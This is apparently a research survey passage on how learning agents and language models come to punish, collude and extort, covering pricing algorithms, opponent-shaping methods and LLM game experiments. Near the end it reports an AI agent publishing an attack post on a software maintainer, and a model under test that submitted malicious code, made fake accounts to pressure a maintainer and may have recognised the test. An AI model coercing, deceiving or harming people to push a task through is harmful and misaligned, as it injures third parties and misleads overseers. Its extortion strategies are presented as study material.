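Retaliation can pay by making price cuts unprofitable. Suppose two petrol stations each sell 100 litres a day at a profit of 10 cents a litre, and so make €10 a day each. If one cuts its profit to 9 cents a litre and attracts all the customers, it makes €18 that day. If the other responds with a three-day price war in which both make only 2 cents a litre, each makes €2 a day. Over the four days, the station that cut its price makes €24 instead of the €40 it could have made by leaving the price alone. As with grim trigger, the threat is credible without anger, because a station makes €2 a day by matching a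 low price next door and nothing by staying at the old price.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020), Q-learners set prices in a simulated market with profit as their only reward. They learned to keep prices above the competitive level. To find out why, the researchers forced one agent to cut its price for a single period. Its rival cut its own price in response, and both prices then gradually climbed back. The agents had therefore learned to punish price cuts temporarily, although nobody had told them to punish or given them a special action for it.

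The forced price cut matters because high prices alone don't prove retaliation. Bertrand and colleagues point out that learners with no memory of past prices can also end up charging too much. These agents have failed to learn to compete, and they can't punish a rival's price cut because they can't base their next price on it.

Critics doubt that the simulated result would carry over to real markets. The agents needed hundreds of thousands of pricing periods to learn their strategies, and a shop that changed its prices daily would take more than 270 years to reach even 100,000. A firm could train its algorithm in a simulation first, but its real rival might respond differently from the simulated one. The result that Bertrand and colleagues proved may also be fragile, since the proof relies on optimistic starting estimates, little exploration and two players that share a table. But the researchers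 saw the same kind of cooperation in experiments with neural networks, where designers have much less control over the starting estimates.

Assad and colleagues (2024) studied a real market, German petrol stations, where pricing software based on machine learning spread after 2017. According to Bertrand and colleagues' summary, adopting the software raised profit margins only where several competitors used it. If the software had just been better at predicting demand, a station adopting it alone should have gained something too. The pattern therefore fits algorithms that learn to avoid competing with each other, but margins don't show whether the threat of a price war was holding prices up. To find that out, researchers would need to see how rivals respond when one station cuts its price for a reason unrelated to the market.

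### Punishment that cannot pay

The price-setting agents do well on the redress test, since the price war ends and both sides return to the higher price. Morri and colleagues' agent does less well because, once it turns hostile, it stops evaluating its partner until the fixed period is over. A partner that immediately went back to cooperating would still face the rest of the punishment.

The last-round and stranger tests are hard to apply to agents this simple. The agent trained by Su and colleagues takes at most the last two rounds as input, so it can't distinguish round 20 from round 12 or a new opponent from an old one. It would retaliate against a stranger in the final round, but only because it can't detect either difference.

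Tang and colleagues came closer to testing whether agents punish an offender they can't deter. They paired their agents with opponents programmed to always defect. The complete agent punished these opponents often at first, then less and less. A version without the rule for reducing ineffective punishment kept punishing at a high rate. That version has a retaliatory disposition in the behavioural sense, but its designers built it in. Against partners that could learn, the two versions scored almost the same (24.63 and 24.62 in the coin game), because those partners soon stopped defecting and left little to punish. A developer who tested the agents only against each other would hardly have noticed the difference.

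When agents learn to harm others from reward alone, the behaviour can fade once it stops earning reward. Perolat and colleagues' agents gave up the beam early in training, when it brought them nothing. But a punishing rule can also persist after the dilemma that made it useful is gone. *Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation for repeated harmony game* (Komatsu, 2026) reports this in a game where cooperating always earns more in the current round, so nobody needs to be deterred from defecting. Two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets 1. Komatsu started pairs of Q-learners with the rule win-stay, lose-shift. Of 1,000 pairs, 999 kept the rule when the agents made only 2% of their early moves at random, but all 1,000 dropped it and learned to cooperate unconditionally when they began by moving entirely at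 random.

After a defection, each agent that kept the rule expected the other to defect in the next round. Defecting too gave up 1 point in that round but restored cooperation, worth 3 points, one round sooner. Punishing was therefore still the best response to a partner that followed the same rule, not a sign of vengefulness. The agents also explored so little that they had little chance of discovering that both could do without punishment.

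## Simulations: agents that learn to extort each other

An agent can defect to punish a partner that has cheated, or to take more than an equal share from one that never has. A strategy is extortionate if it makes cooperation the other player's best reply while keeping the larger share of the gains. Some learning agents discover such strategies from reward alone, and in several experiments they do so before they learn to cooperate.

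### How to extort in the prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists long assumed that no simple strategy could force an unfair split in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that such strategies exist. Let P be the 1 point that each player gets for mutual defection, and let s_X and s_Y be the players' average scores over a long game. Player X can choose a strategy that guarantees

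s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P)

whatever player Y does. The number χ (the Greek letter chi) is the extortion factor. If χ is 3, X gains three points above the mutual-defection score for every point that Y gains above it.

One strategy with χ = 3 looks only at the previous round:

| Previous round | X's points above 1 | Y's points above 1 | X's minus three times Y's | X's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
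| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 (85%) |
| Only X cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 (50%) |
| Only Y cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 (27%) |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column shows why this works. Each number, divided by 26, gives X's chance of changing its move, with negative numbers for changes from cooperating to defecting and positive numbers for changes back. After mutual cooperation, for example, X defects with probability 4/26. Over a long game, X must change in each direction about equally often, so the column must average zero over the rounds played. This average also equals (s_X − 1) − 3(s_Y − 1), which gives the equation above. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a general proof along these lines.

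If Y cooperates in every round, X cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4. Y then averages 3 × 7/11 = 1.91 points, and X averages (3 × 7 + 5 × 4)/11 = 3.73. Y can't score higher, and because the two scores rise and fall together, Y also maximises X's score when it maximises its own.

The higher X sets χ, the less incentive Y has to cooperate. At χ = 10, Y gets only 1.31 points by always cooperating, compared with 1 by always defecting. At χ = 1 the split is fair, and tit-for-tat is one of the strategies that enforce it.

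Press and Dyson simulated a naive learner, which repeatedly made small changes to raise its own score, playing against an extorter with χ = 5. In every run, the learner ended up giving the extorter the highest score the strategy allows, 3.94 points, while scoring 1.59 itself.

### Where extortion lasts

Two extorters do badly together. If each tries to gain three times as much as the other, both can succeed only when neither gains anything, so each gets 1 point per round. As extortion becomes more common in a population, extorters meet each other more often.

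In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, selection didn't favour extortion in reasonably large populations, but extortion did help cooperation get started. In a population of constant defectors, extorters earn the same as everyone else and can spread by chance. Once defectors are rare, the win-stay, lose-shift strategy takes over. With the payoffs they used, extortion did well only in populations of about ten or fewer, where an agent can succeed by doing better than its few rivals, as it can under relative scoring.

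The result changes when the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes living inside it, because extorters then never play each other. Hilbe and colleagues found that extortion could last in whichever population evolved more slowly, and in one simulation the hosts ended up with more than 90% of the gains. Once a victim cooperates fully, an extorter could earn more for a while by always defecting, but the victim would then stop cooperating. A population that adapts slowly doesn't switch to defection, so its slowness keeps it committed to extortion.

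A deployed language model may be in a similar position, since its weights change rarely while the people and agents dealing with it adjust within a single conversation. That would make extortion easier to sustain, but the model would still have to learn to extort during training.

### Shaping what the other agent learns

In opponent shaping, an agent chooses its actions to influence what the other agent learns, whereas a naive learner ignores this influence. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method, LOLA.

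A naive learner changes its policy in the direction that most improves its score against its partner's current policy. A LOLA agent predicts the partner's next learning step and tries to improve its own score after that step. If V₁ and V₂ are the two agents' expected scores, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that define their policies, LOLA adds to the usual update a term proportional to

(∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

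The first factor measures how much the agent would gain from a change in its partner's policy. The second measures how much the agent can influence what its partner learns.

Wolfe and Plotkin's game, in which a player who cooperates loses 1/2 point and gives the other player 1 point, shows why this leads to tit-for-tat. Let q be the agent's probability of cooperating after the partner defects, and q + r its probability after the partner cooperates. As in their calculation, the partner learns to cooperate more if r is above 1/2. Raising q alone gives the partner more points but doesn't change what the partner learns.

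A naive agent would lower both q and r, because higher values make it cooperate more often, which loses it points. A LOLA agent lowers q for the same reason, but the extra term pushes r up. If that push is stronger than the pressure to lower r, the agent ends up with q = 0 and r = 1, which is tit-for-tat.

In the experiments by Foerster and colleagues, LOLA agents paired with each other played tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for pairs of naive learners. LOLA pairs averaged −1.06 per round and naive pairs −1.98, in a game where mutual cooperation scored −1 and mutual defection −2.

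Garrido-Merchán connects this to commitment. A player that commits to a strategy before its partner responds has to consider how the partner will adapt. Opponent-shaping methods approximate that calculation, which LOLA does by calculating one learning step ahead.

The same update can produce an unequal deal. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, it averaged −1.28 and the learner −1.54. Both did better than under mutual defection, but the LOLA agent got more of the gain. LOLA also assumes its partner is naive, which is wrong when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent's update assumes it can shape the other without having to adapt in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces some of LOLA's failures to agents trying to "enforce compliance".

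The results can be disastrous in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 point and the other gains 1, but if both go straight, each loses 100. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, found that LOLA agents learned to go straight. Against naive learners, the LOLA agent earned 0.94 per round to the learner's −0.97, but two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96 each. In bargaining theory, two players with incompatible commitments deadlock in the same way.

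Lu and colleagues' own method, M-FOS, optimizes over a much longer horizon than LOLA. It treats each of the partner's learning updates as one move in a longer game and trains the agent on its total score across 100 updates. In the prisoner's dilemma, the M-FOS agent averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14, worse than it would have scored under mutual defection.

M-FOS achieved this by changing its strategy as the learner changed. It played something close to tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between extortion and defection. The learner adjusted too slowly to protect itself. This approach failed against a partner that could work out the best reply to M-FOS's next strategy, and M-FOS settled on something close to Press and Dyson's extortion. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that human theorists had described these strategies only about a decade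 earlier and that M-FOS had no prior information about them.

Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS agents against naive learners at first and then, increasingly, against other M-FOS agents. When paired with each other, these agents averaged a score of −1.01, which is almost full cooperation, and mostly played tit-for-tat.

### From mutual extortion to cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains in three steps why a method that teaches extortion also teaches cooperation.

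An agent that can shape its partner's learning first learns to extort naive learners, even if it starts out always defecting. When two such extorters meet, cooperation is each one's best reply to the other's strategy, so both learn to move from extortion to cooperation. Agents can learn all of this in one mixed group, where naive learners give them a reason to leave mutual defection and try extortion, and other shaping agents push them from extortion towards cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues found that groups made up only of shaping agents stayed stuck in mutual defection.

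This also explains why LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few learning steps ahead but got low scores when they looked many steps ahead. Meulemans and colleagues froze the policy of one low-scoring agent and trained a new naive learner against it. The learner ended up cooperating on unfair terms. The low scores therefore came from two extorters blocking each other, although their scores alone made them look like ordinary defectors.

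These experiments divided agents by design into those that shape and those that learn naively. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, showed that the same process can happen without that division. They trained small neural networks that could remember an entire 100-round game. In each round, both players earned 1 point if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 2 points and the cooperator lost 1.

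Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a randomly generated fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to infer it from its moves. Weis and colleagues trained some agents with PPI, which learns to predict how a game will continue and uses those predictions to plan, and others with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method. Across ten runs with different random seeds, agents trained with either method ended up cooperating with each other.

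To see how this happened, Weis and colleagues ran the stages separately, starting with PPI. They first trained agents only against the random strategies. These agents learned to identify an opponent during the game and adopt the best reply to it, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning, and language models do it too.

The researchers then froze one of these adaptive agents and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent could no longer learn from one game to the next, but it still adapted within each game. The new agent learned to extort it by exploiting this adaptation to make it cooperate on unequal terms. Finally, two agents that had learned extortion trained against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during a game, and training then reinforced the change until both cooperated.

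The evidence for this last stage is weaker with A2C. The A2C extorter earned more against its frozen victim than the PPI extorter did, about 1.25 points per round compared with about 0.9. But when two A2C extorters trained together, they moved towards cooperation and then, in some of the five runs, fell back into mutual defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

They also tested which parts of the set-up were necessary. In one version, they told each agent at the start of the game whether it faced another learner or a fixed strategy and, if fixed, what that strategy was. In another, they removed the fixed strategies, so agents met only other learners. Both versions ended in mutual defection.

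Weis and colleagues attribute the collapse to the fact that neither version required agents to work out who they were playing. An agent that can't adapt to its partner during a game can't be shaped by that partner, so extortion can't lead to cooperation. Removing the fixed strategies also changed the PPI agents' initial training data, which could have contributed to their collapse. But the A2C agents, which had no such initial training, collapsed too.

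If this account is right, pressure to coerce others can arise when agents that adapt to their partners train together, each for its own score, even without an unusual reward or a malicious designer. But the demonstration used small networks playing one game with two possible moves, and larger agents may find other ways to cooperate.

### Whether agents keep exploiting weaker partners

An agent that has learned to cooperate with its equals may still exploit a partner that can't influence its learning in return. The clearest evidence comes from Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. They trained a neural network to serve as an agent's learning rule, which determines how the agent changes its policy after each match. The agent could see both players' moves but not its partner's policy or learning method.

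Two copies of this agent cooperated with each other in 99.8% of the final rounds. Against a naive learner, the agent cooperated in only 16.4% of rounds by the end, while the learner cooperated in 92.9%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the games with the agent fixed at its final policy from the first match, the learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. The learner's high cooperation in the original games therefore depended on how the agent changed its policy over time.

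Meulemans and colleagues also found that their agents cooperated with each other and extorted naive learners, without being told which type they faced. A developer who tested agents from either study only against copies of themselves would see almost only cooperation.

These agents met naive learners throughout training, though, so exploiting them continued to earn reward. Lee and colleagues, for example, gave naive learners 40% of the training weight. The results show that an agent can cooperate with equals while exploiting weaker partners, but not that it would keep exploiting them once that was no longer rewarded.

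The other experiments don't settle this either. The final M-FOS agents had stopped meeting naive learners by the end of training, so they would have been good subjects for a test, but Lu and colleagues report only how they played each other. Weis and colleagues found that agents partway through training tried to extort other learners at the start of a game, but don't report whether the finished agents would still extort the frozen adaptive agent. A direct test would pair the finished agents with that weaker partner, then repeat the pairing after they had trained for a long time only with cooperative equals.

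An exploited agent can still do better than it would have with a different partner. When Meulemans and colleagues tested their agents in a two-player version of the river-cleaning game, naive partners did more of the cleaning than the trained agent. They also zapped less, and they earned more than naive partners of agents trained with other methods. The M-FOS agent's victim in the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, would have been better off if both had defected.

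### Coercion without a grievance

Extortion is meant to influence what the victim will do, while anger responds to something the offender has already done. One extortionate strategy with χ = 3 defects without provocation after 15% of rounds in which both players cooperated. It cooperates half the time after the victim cheats it, but only 27% of the time after it cheats a cooperating victim. An angry player would cooperate less after being cheated than after cheating. Other strategies with χ = 3 retaliate more reliably, but they all sometimes defect against a partner that has just cooperated.

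Extortion also fails the redress test. A victim that cooperates in every round has nothing to make amends for, yet the extorter keeps taking the larger share.

The prisoner's dilemma experiments can't show whether extorters would also punish at a loss to themselves, because defecting always earns more in the current round than cooperating. The LOLA agents that crashed in Chicken lost points by refusing to give way. But they had learned to go straight because this makes most learning partners swerve, and they would do so whether or not a partner had wronged them first.

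Anger may be more useful to the victim. Press and Dyson note that a victim that understands its position can treat extortion as an ultimatum game and refuse to cooperate, hoping the extorter will ask for less. With χ = 3, refusing lowers the victim's score by 0.91 points per round, from 1.91 to 1, and the extorter's by 2.73. If the extorter is still learning, a partner that refuses unfair terms could teach it to offer better ones. Training among such extorters could therefore favour something like the ill-tempered responder that rejects low offers.

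Refusing an extorter that doesn't adjust, or has "gone to lunch" in Press and Dyson's phrase, only lowers the victim's payoff. Lee and colleagues saw a similar problem in a version of Chicken where a player got 0 for a crash and 1 for swerving while the other went straight. Their agent wouldn't give way to two rivals that had trained only against naive learners, and the rivals kept going straight, so most of its rounds against them ended in a crash. The agents in Weis and colleagues' experiment escaped mutual extortion by yielding to each other, without either having to hold out.

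## Language models as released: games and incidents

Language models may have learned to retaliate from human text, so any experiment that trains them together needs a baseline. Released models are the best baseline available, although developers seldom disclose whether they trained them with other agents.

### Paying to punish strangers

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models punish unfairness towards others. An observer watches one player divide 30 points with another, either equally or in the divider's own favour, up to 20–10. The observer has 10 points and can give up a randomly set number of them, from 0 to 9, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Each round has a new pair of players, so the observer gains nothing later by punishing.

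The researchers compared 1,159 adults with 4,068 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and o3-mini or on DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each agent played a real participant, whose age, gender and personality scores were in its instructions.

All four models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishing required more points. The models came closer to following an all-or-nothing rule. Their punishment jumped between an equal split and 16–14, then stayed high up to 20–10. The number of points required affected them less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when it had to give up more points. An agent that followed this rule strictly would give up 9 of its 10 points to wipe out the earnings of someone who had kept one point more than a fair share.

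Before deciding, each agent also rated how pleasant and how intense its feelings were. In every model except GPT-3.5, agents punished more when they rated their feelings as more unpleasant, and this link was stronger than in people. When Liu and colleagues left out the question about feelings, the agents punished less.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models use something like an emotional state to decide, and that the link isn't merely a pattern inherited from human text. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because the models could have learned the link from human writing, where people who have just said they are furious are more likely to punish someone than people who have said nothing. A model that has learned this will punish more after writing down a very negative rating, because punishment is the more likely continuation. It's also unclear whether the effect depends on asking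 about feelings. People punished less after solving a maths problem on the same grid than after rating their emotions, but for the models, the study compared a question about feelings only with no question at all. Any question that drew attention to the unfair split might have had a similar effect.

These agents lost points by punishing strangers and had nothing to gain from it, which is how an agent with a lasting disposition to punish would behave. But they were observers whom nobody had harmed, so they weren't retaliating. It's also doubtful that the points mattered to them. Nobody had trained these models to earn points in this game, and an agent playing a fair-minded person may treat 9 points as just a number in a story. A model trained to earn points might be far more careful with them.

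The models are also old, the newest dating from May 2025. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and they responded to the price more than the other two did. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let agents choose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't. It found that reasoning models tended to free-ride, which also suggests that they act to increase their own payoffs. Newer models may therefore punish less indiscriminately than GPT-3.5 did.

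### Punished agents that did not retaliate

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested directly for retaliation and found almost none. The agents played the same group-project game with punishment as the people in the human experiments, in fixed groups of four for ten rounds. Teo used six versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

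The correlation between the punishment agents received in one round and the punishment they gave in the next was close to zero for every model, ranging from −0.13 to +0.12. Teo takes this to mean that the agents did not retaliate, since retaliating agents should punish more after receiving more punishment.

The instructions that Teo prints suggest a simpler explanation. When an agent decided whom to punish, its prompt listed what each member had contributed in that round, but not any punishment the agent had received. The prompt also stated that members would not know who had punished them. An agent can't retaliate for something it doesn't know about, so the correlation would have been near zero even for a very vengeful model. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether these models are vengeful.

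Teo's data on whom the agents punished are more informative. In people, revenge may explain why some punish generous members. The models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters also punished high contributors more than low ones. The 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models already did so in the first round, before any agent had been punished, so it can't have been revenge. The 7-billion-parameter model is harder to explain, because it punished low contributors more in the first round but high contributors more over the whole game. The 32-billion-parameter model mostly punished low contributors. Teo warns that these patterns shifted with the wording of the prompt and need replication.

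### Why the results disagree

Liu and colleagues' agents received a personality profile that included a score for how strongly the person reacts to injustice, then saw one unfair act and chose whether to punish or accept it. Teo's agents instead had to distribute punishment among three members whose contributions might differ by only a few tokens. Model size probably matters too, since DeepSeek's models have more than 20 times as many parameters as the largest model Teo used, and the smaller Qwen models often couldn't direct punishment at free riders.

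Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran twelve models through several games, including a similar group project with punishment. Most models punished in nearly every run, but Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never did. Conclusions about whether language models punish can therefore depend on which models a researcher tests.

Punishment also did not reliably raise contributions the way it does in people. When punishment was available, last-round contributions fell in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare, and the models that spent most on punishment had the largest falls. Teo found small falls at every model size, whereas contributions rose by about 12 of the 20 tokens in the human study used for comparison. The agents seem to have learned that punishment is part of this kind of game, but not how to use it to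 change behaviour.

Small changes in the instructions can affect behavior as much as the choice of model. In Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, listing the two moves in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points, and asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its rate by 99 points. Neither change altered the payoffs. Results from a single set of instructions therefore can't establish that a model has any lasting disposition.

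Bin Tareaf's version of the ultimatum game can show whether a model's refusal depends on how unfair the offer is. Each model received a fixed series of offers between 10 and 50 points out of 100. Gemma-2 and Qwen1.5 rejected nearly all of them, even though a rejection earned nothing. A high total rejection rate isn't enough to identify the ill-tempered responders of bargaining theory, because a responder that also turns down an equal split isn't reacting to unfairness, and a proposer can't get it to accept by offering more.

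In another version, a responder that rejected an offer received 40 points, so it should have rejected everything below 40. Only one model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with about 7 billion parameters, did so reliably. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. People start to refuse offers at close to the same level in the ordinary game, and Bin Tareaf thinks the model had memorised the human threshold. Some apparent retaliation by language models may likewise be a memorised result from human experiments, applied whether or not it fits the situation.

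### Grudges in repeated games

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata et al., 2023), GPT-4 played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a program that defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection, as if it were playing grim trigger. When the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it resumed cooperating in the third round. People also forgive more readily when they know that a defection might have been an accident.

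GPT-4 may have been taking advantage of a harmless partner, although its behavior looks like a grudge that an excuse can end. When told in advance that the program would defect once and cooperate in every other round, GPT-4 defected in every round.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) put small models from three companies into tournaments with classic strategies such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. After each phase, the strategies with the highest average scores gained copies at the expense of the others. The researchers also varied the chance that a match would end after each round and told the models that chance.

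If a match has a 10% chance of ending after each round, the discount factor δ is 0.9, high enough for grim trigger to deter defection. At a 75% chance, δ is 0.25 and a self-interested player should defect. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85% of its moves at the 10% chance and 2% at the 75% chance, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88% and 96%, respectively. In the shorter matches, selection eliminated GPT-4o mini by the third phase and raised the number of Gemini agents from 2 to 16 out of 24, although the two models' average scores over the tournament differed by less than 2%.

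Payne and Alloui-Cros call Gemini ruthless because it exploited cooperators and retaliated against defectors. Most of this behavior looks like a policy that scores well, though, because it changed with the expected length of the match. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which played in only one tournament, was the most likely to cooperate again after a partner had exploited it. The differences between companies' models suggest that training affects how forgiving a model is, even when all the models have been trained on a great deal of human text. However, Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and all of these models are now out of date.

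### Attacking first and hitting back

A model that attacks readily isn't necessarily retaliating. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), agents repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing. The best outcome for an agent was to attack a peaceful opponent, and the worst was to be attacked while doing nothing. The first attack ended the game, so an agent that was attacked could not retaliate.

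With two agents and an unknown number of rounds, 65% of games ended in an attack. In 51 of those 52 games, the attack came in the first round, before either agent had done anything to the other. GPT-5 explained one attack as a way to avoid the worst payoff. When agents knew there would be exactly ten rounds, every game ended in an attack, mostly in the first round, as backward induction predicts. Letting agents exchange public messages reduced the share of games ending in an attack to 42.5%.

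The models differed widely here too. Across all versions of the game, 96% of games between GPT-5 agents ended in an attack, compared with 32.5% of games between agents using Anthropic's Sonnet. The Sonnet agents never attacked in the basic game but attacked in every game of known length. Their restraint seems to have depended on the possibility that the game would continue for a long time.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested what happens after a betrayal. Two Gemini Pro agents played a market game like the earlier example of two sellers, in which the price was 15 minus total sales. Self-interested sellers would each sell 5 units and earn 25. Over five rounds, the agents reduced their sales to 3.75 units each and earned 28.1 each.

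In the sixth round, the researchers made one seller betray the other by raising its sales to 5.625 units, and the other agent responded by raising its own to 5. About three quarters of that response was in the agent's own interest, because the most profitable response to 5.625 is about 4.69 units. The remaining quarter lowered the agent's earnings by only 0.1 but lowered the betrayer's by almost 1.8. It may have been intended as punishment, but 5 units is also what two self-interested sellers would settle on, so the agent may simply have gone back to competing.

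Whatever its purpose, the response ended quickly. When the researchers made the betrayer reduce its sales to 2.5 units, the agent returned to 3.75, although selling 6.25 would have earned it more in that round. In the last round of another game, the agent stopped punishing and chose whatever earned it most. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it had no future rounds to protect. In both the redress test and the last-round test, the agent therefore behaved like a player that retaliates only when retaliation is profitable. The evidence comes from a few illustrative games, and the results may depend heavily on the prompt. In their other game, one of the prompts told the agent to punish an opponent that exploited it.

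### Apologies and compensation

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, provide the most recent evidence on how language models respond to redress. They told two copies of a model that the copies had just played a round of the prisoner's dilemma, and described the result. Each copy could then apologise before both chose a move for the next round. In a second experiment, a copy that apologised could also take on some of the other's penalty points.

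The table shows how often the victim of a one-sided defection cooperated in the next round.

| Model | After an apology that cost nothing | After an apology with compensation | Cases with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 43% | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66% | 100% | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 100% | 8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 21% | 3% | 30 |

The GPT-5.5 and Gemini victims behaved as the functional definition of anger would predict. Many defected after an apology alone, but all cooperated once the offender had compensated them. The victim had suffered 10 penalty points and the offender none, so the average compensation of 4.4 points for GPT-5.5 and 5 for Gemini left victim and offender roughly equal. One exploited Gemini agent also made a threat in the sense used here. It warned that it would have to start defecting if its partner kept doing so, and then cooperated.

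Claude and Mistral were exceptions. Their victims cooperated less often after compensation than after a free apology, and Mistral's victims almost never cooperated after compensation. This could reflect a grudge that compensation doesn't settle, but confusion about the moves is at least as likely. The game called its moves Option A and Option B, and some agents recommended Option A as the cooperative choice when it was defection.

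The comparison also has limits that apply to all four models. The agents chose whether to compensate their victims, so the games with compensation may have differed in other ways from those without it. GPT-5.5, for instance, failed to compensate its victim only once. Victims also gave up nothing in the round in which they retaliated, as in any ordinary prisoner's dilemma. A better test would assign compensation at random and add a separate punishment move.

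Mistral's messages show that an agent's tone can reveal little about what it will do next. In the experiment without compensation, when the agents knew only about the latest round, Mistral's victims apologised in all 30 games to the agents that had exploited them. The offenders also apologised, but both sides then defected every time.

These four models are newer than most of the others tested in games, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all since released more capable ones.

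### Two incidents involving software maintainers

Incidents outside the laboratory involve real targets and uncontrolled conditions. In February 2026, an AI agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking him, as Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

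The order of events fits revenge, since the agent suffered a setback and then harmed the person responsible. But the agent could also have written the post to get the code accepted, by embarrassing Shambaugh into changing his mind or by making other maintainers more reluctant to refuse. Or it may have been playing a character. Its operator later came forward anonymously and released the agent's personality file, which included instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down. An agent with those instructions might have written an angry post after any disagreement, much as Liu and colleagues' agents acted out the profiles they received.

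These explanations predict different behavior. If the agent was pursuing its task, it should leave the maintainer alone when the decision is final and nobody else will read the post. If the personality file was responsible, removing it should stop the attacks. If neither change makes a difference, a retaliatory disposition becomes more plausible. Nobody can run these comparisons on a single past episode.

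The second incident happened during a test, so it could be repeated. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, describes it in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reports that no harm resulted. The model had internet access and its usual safeguards against hacking were switched off, so the test did not reflect ordinary use.

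This looks much more like pursuing a task than taking revenge. The fake accounts were a way to influence what the maintainer did next, so the conduct is closer to the extortionate agents' coercion than to anger. In its assessment of the incident, Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", which describes deception rather than hostility.

When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often. An agent that wanted revenge should care whether its target had done anything to deserve it, so this result is also evidence against a grievance as the motive, though the replay was not designed to test for one. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so its statements, like Mistral's apologies, did not reliably predict its actions. Newer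 Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the test.

A single incident can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how common it is. People write about the agent that attacks a maintainer, not the agents that accept a refusal. If one agent in 10,000 attacked the person who refused its code, a test of 100 agents would almost certainly miss this, yet a million refusals would lead to about 100 attacks. To find out whether agents take revenge, an experimenter could repeat a scenario like the institute's thousands of times with simulated maintainers. Some would refuse the code politely, some would insult the agent, and some would have no power to accept the code. If agents attacked the rude maintainers more often than the polite ones, even when an attack could no longer get the code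 accepted, that would be evidence of retaliation.

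## Language models trained in multi-agent games

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained four small open language models in multi-agent games and watched how their play changed. The models were two of Alibaba's Qwen models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 3, with between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Small networks trained from scratch often end up in mutual defection, and the researchers wanted to know whether the cooperative norms that language models learn from human text would protect them from it.

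### Three games in which greed pays

The researchers used three games of ten rounds each. One was the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. The models' training data probably included descriptions of this game, so the researchers left its name out of the instructions and called the moves A and B.

In the second game, Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. In the original version, each hat, book or ball is worth either 1 or 10 points to a player, and both players can see all the values. Each player states how many of each item it wants to keep. If their requests for an item total more than ten, the game divides that item in proportion to their requests.

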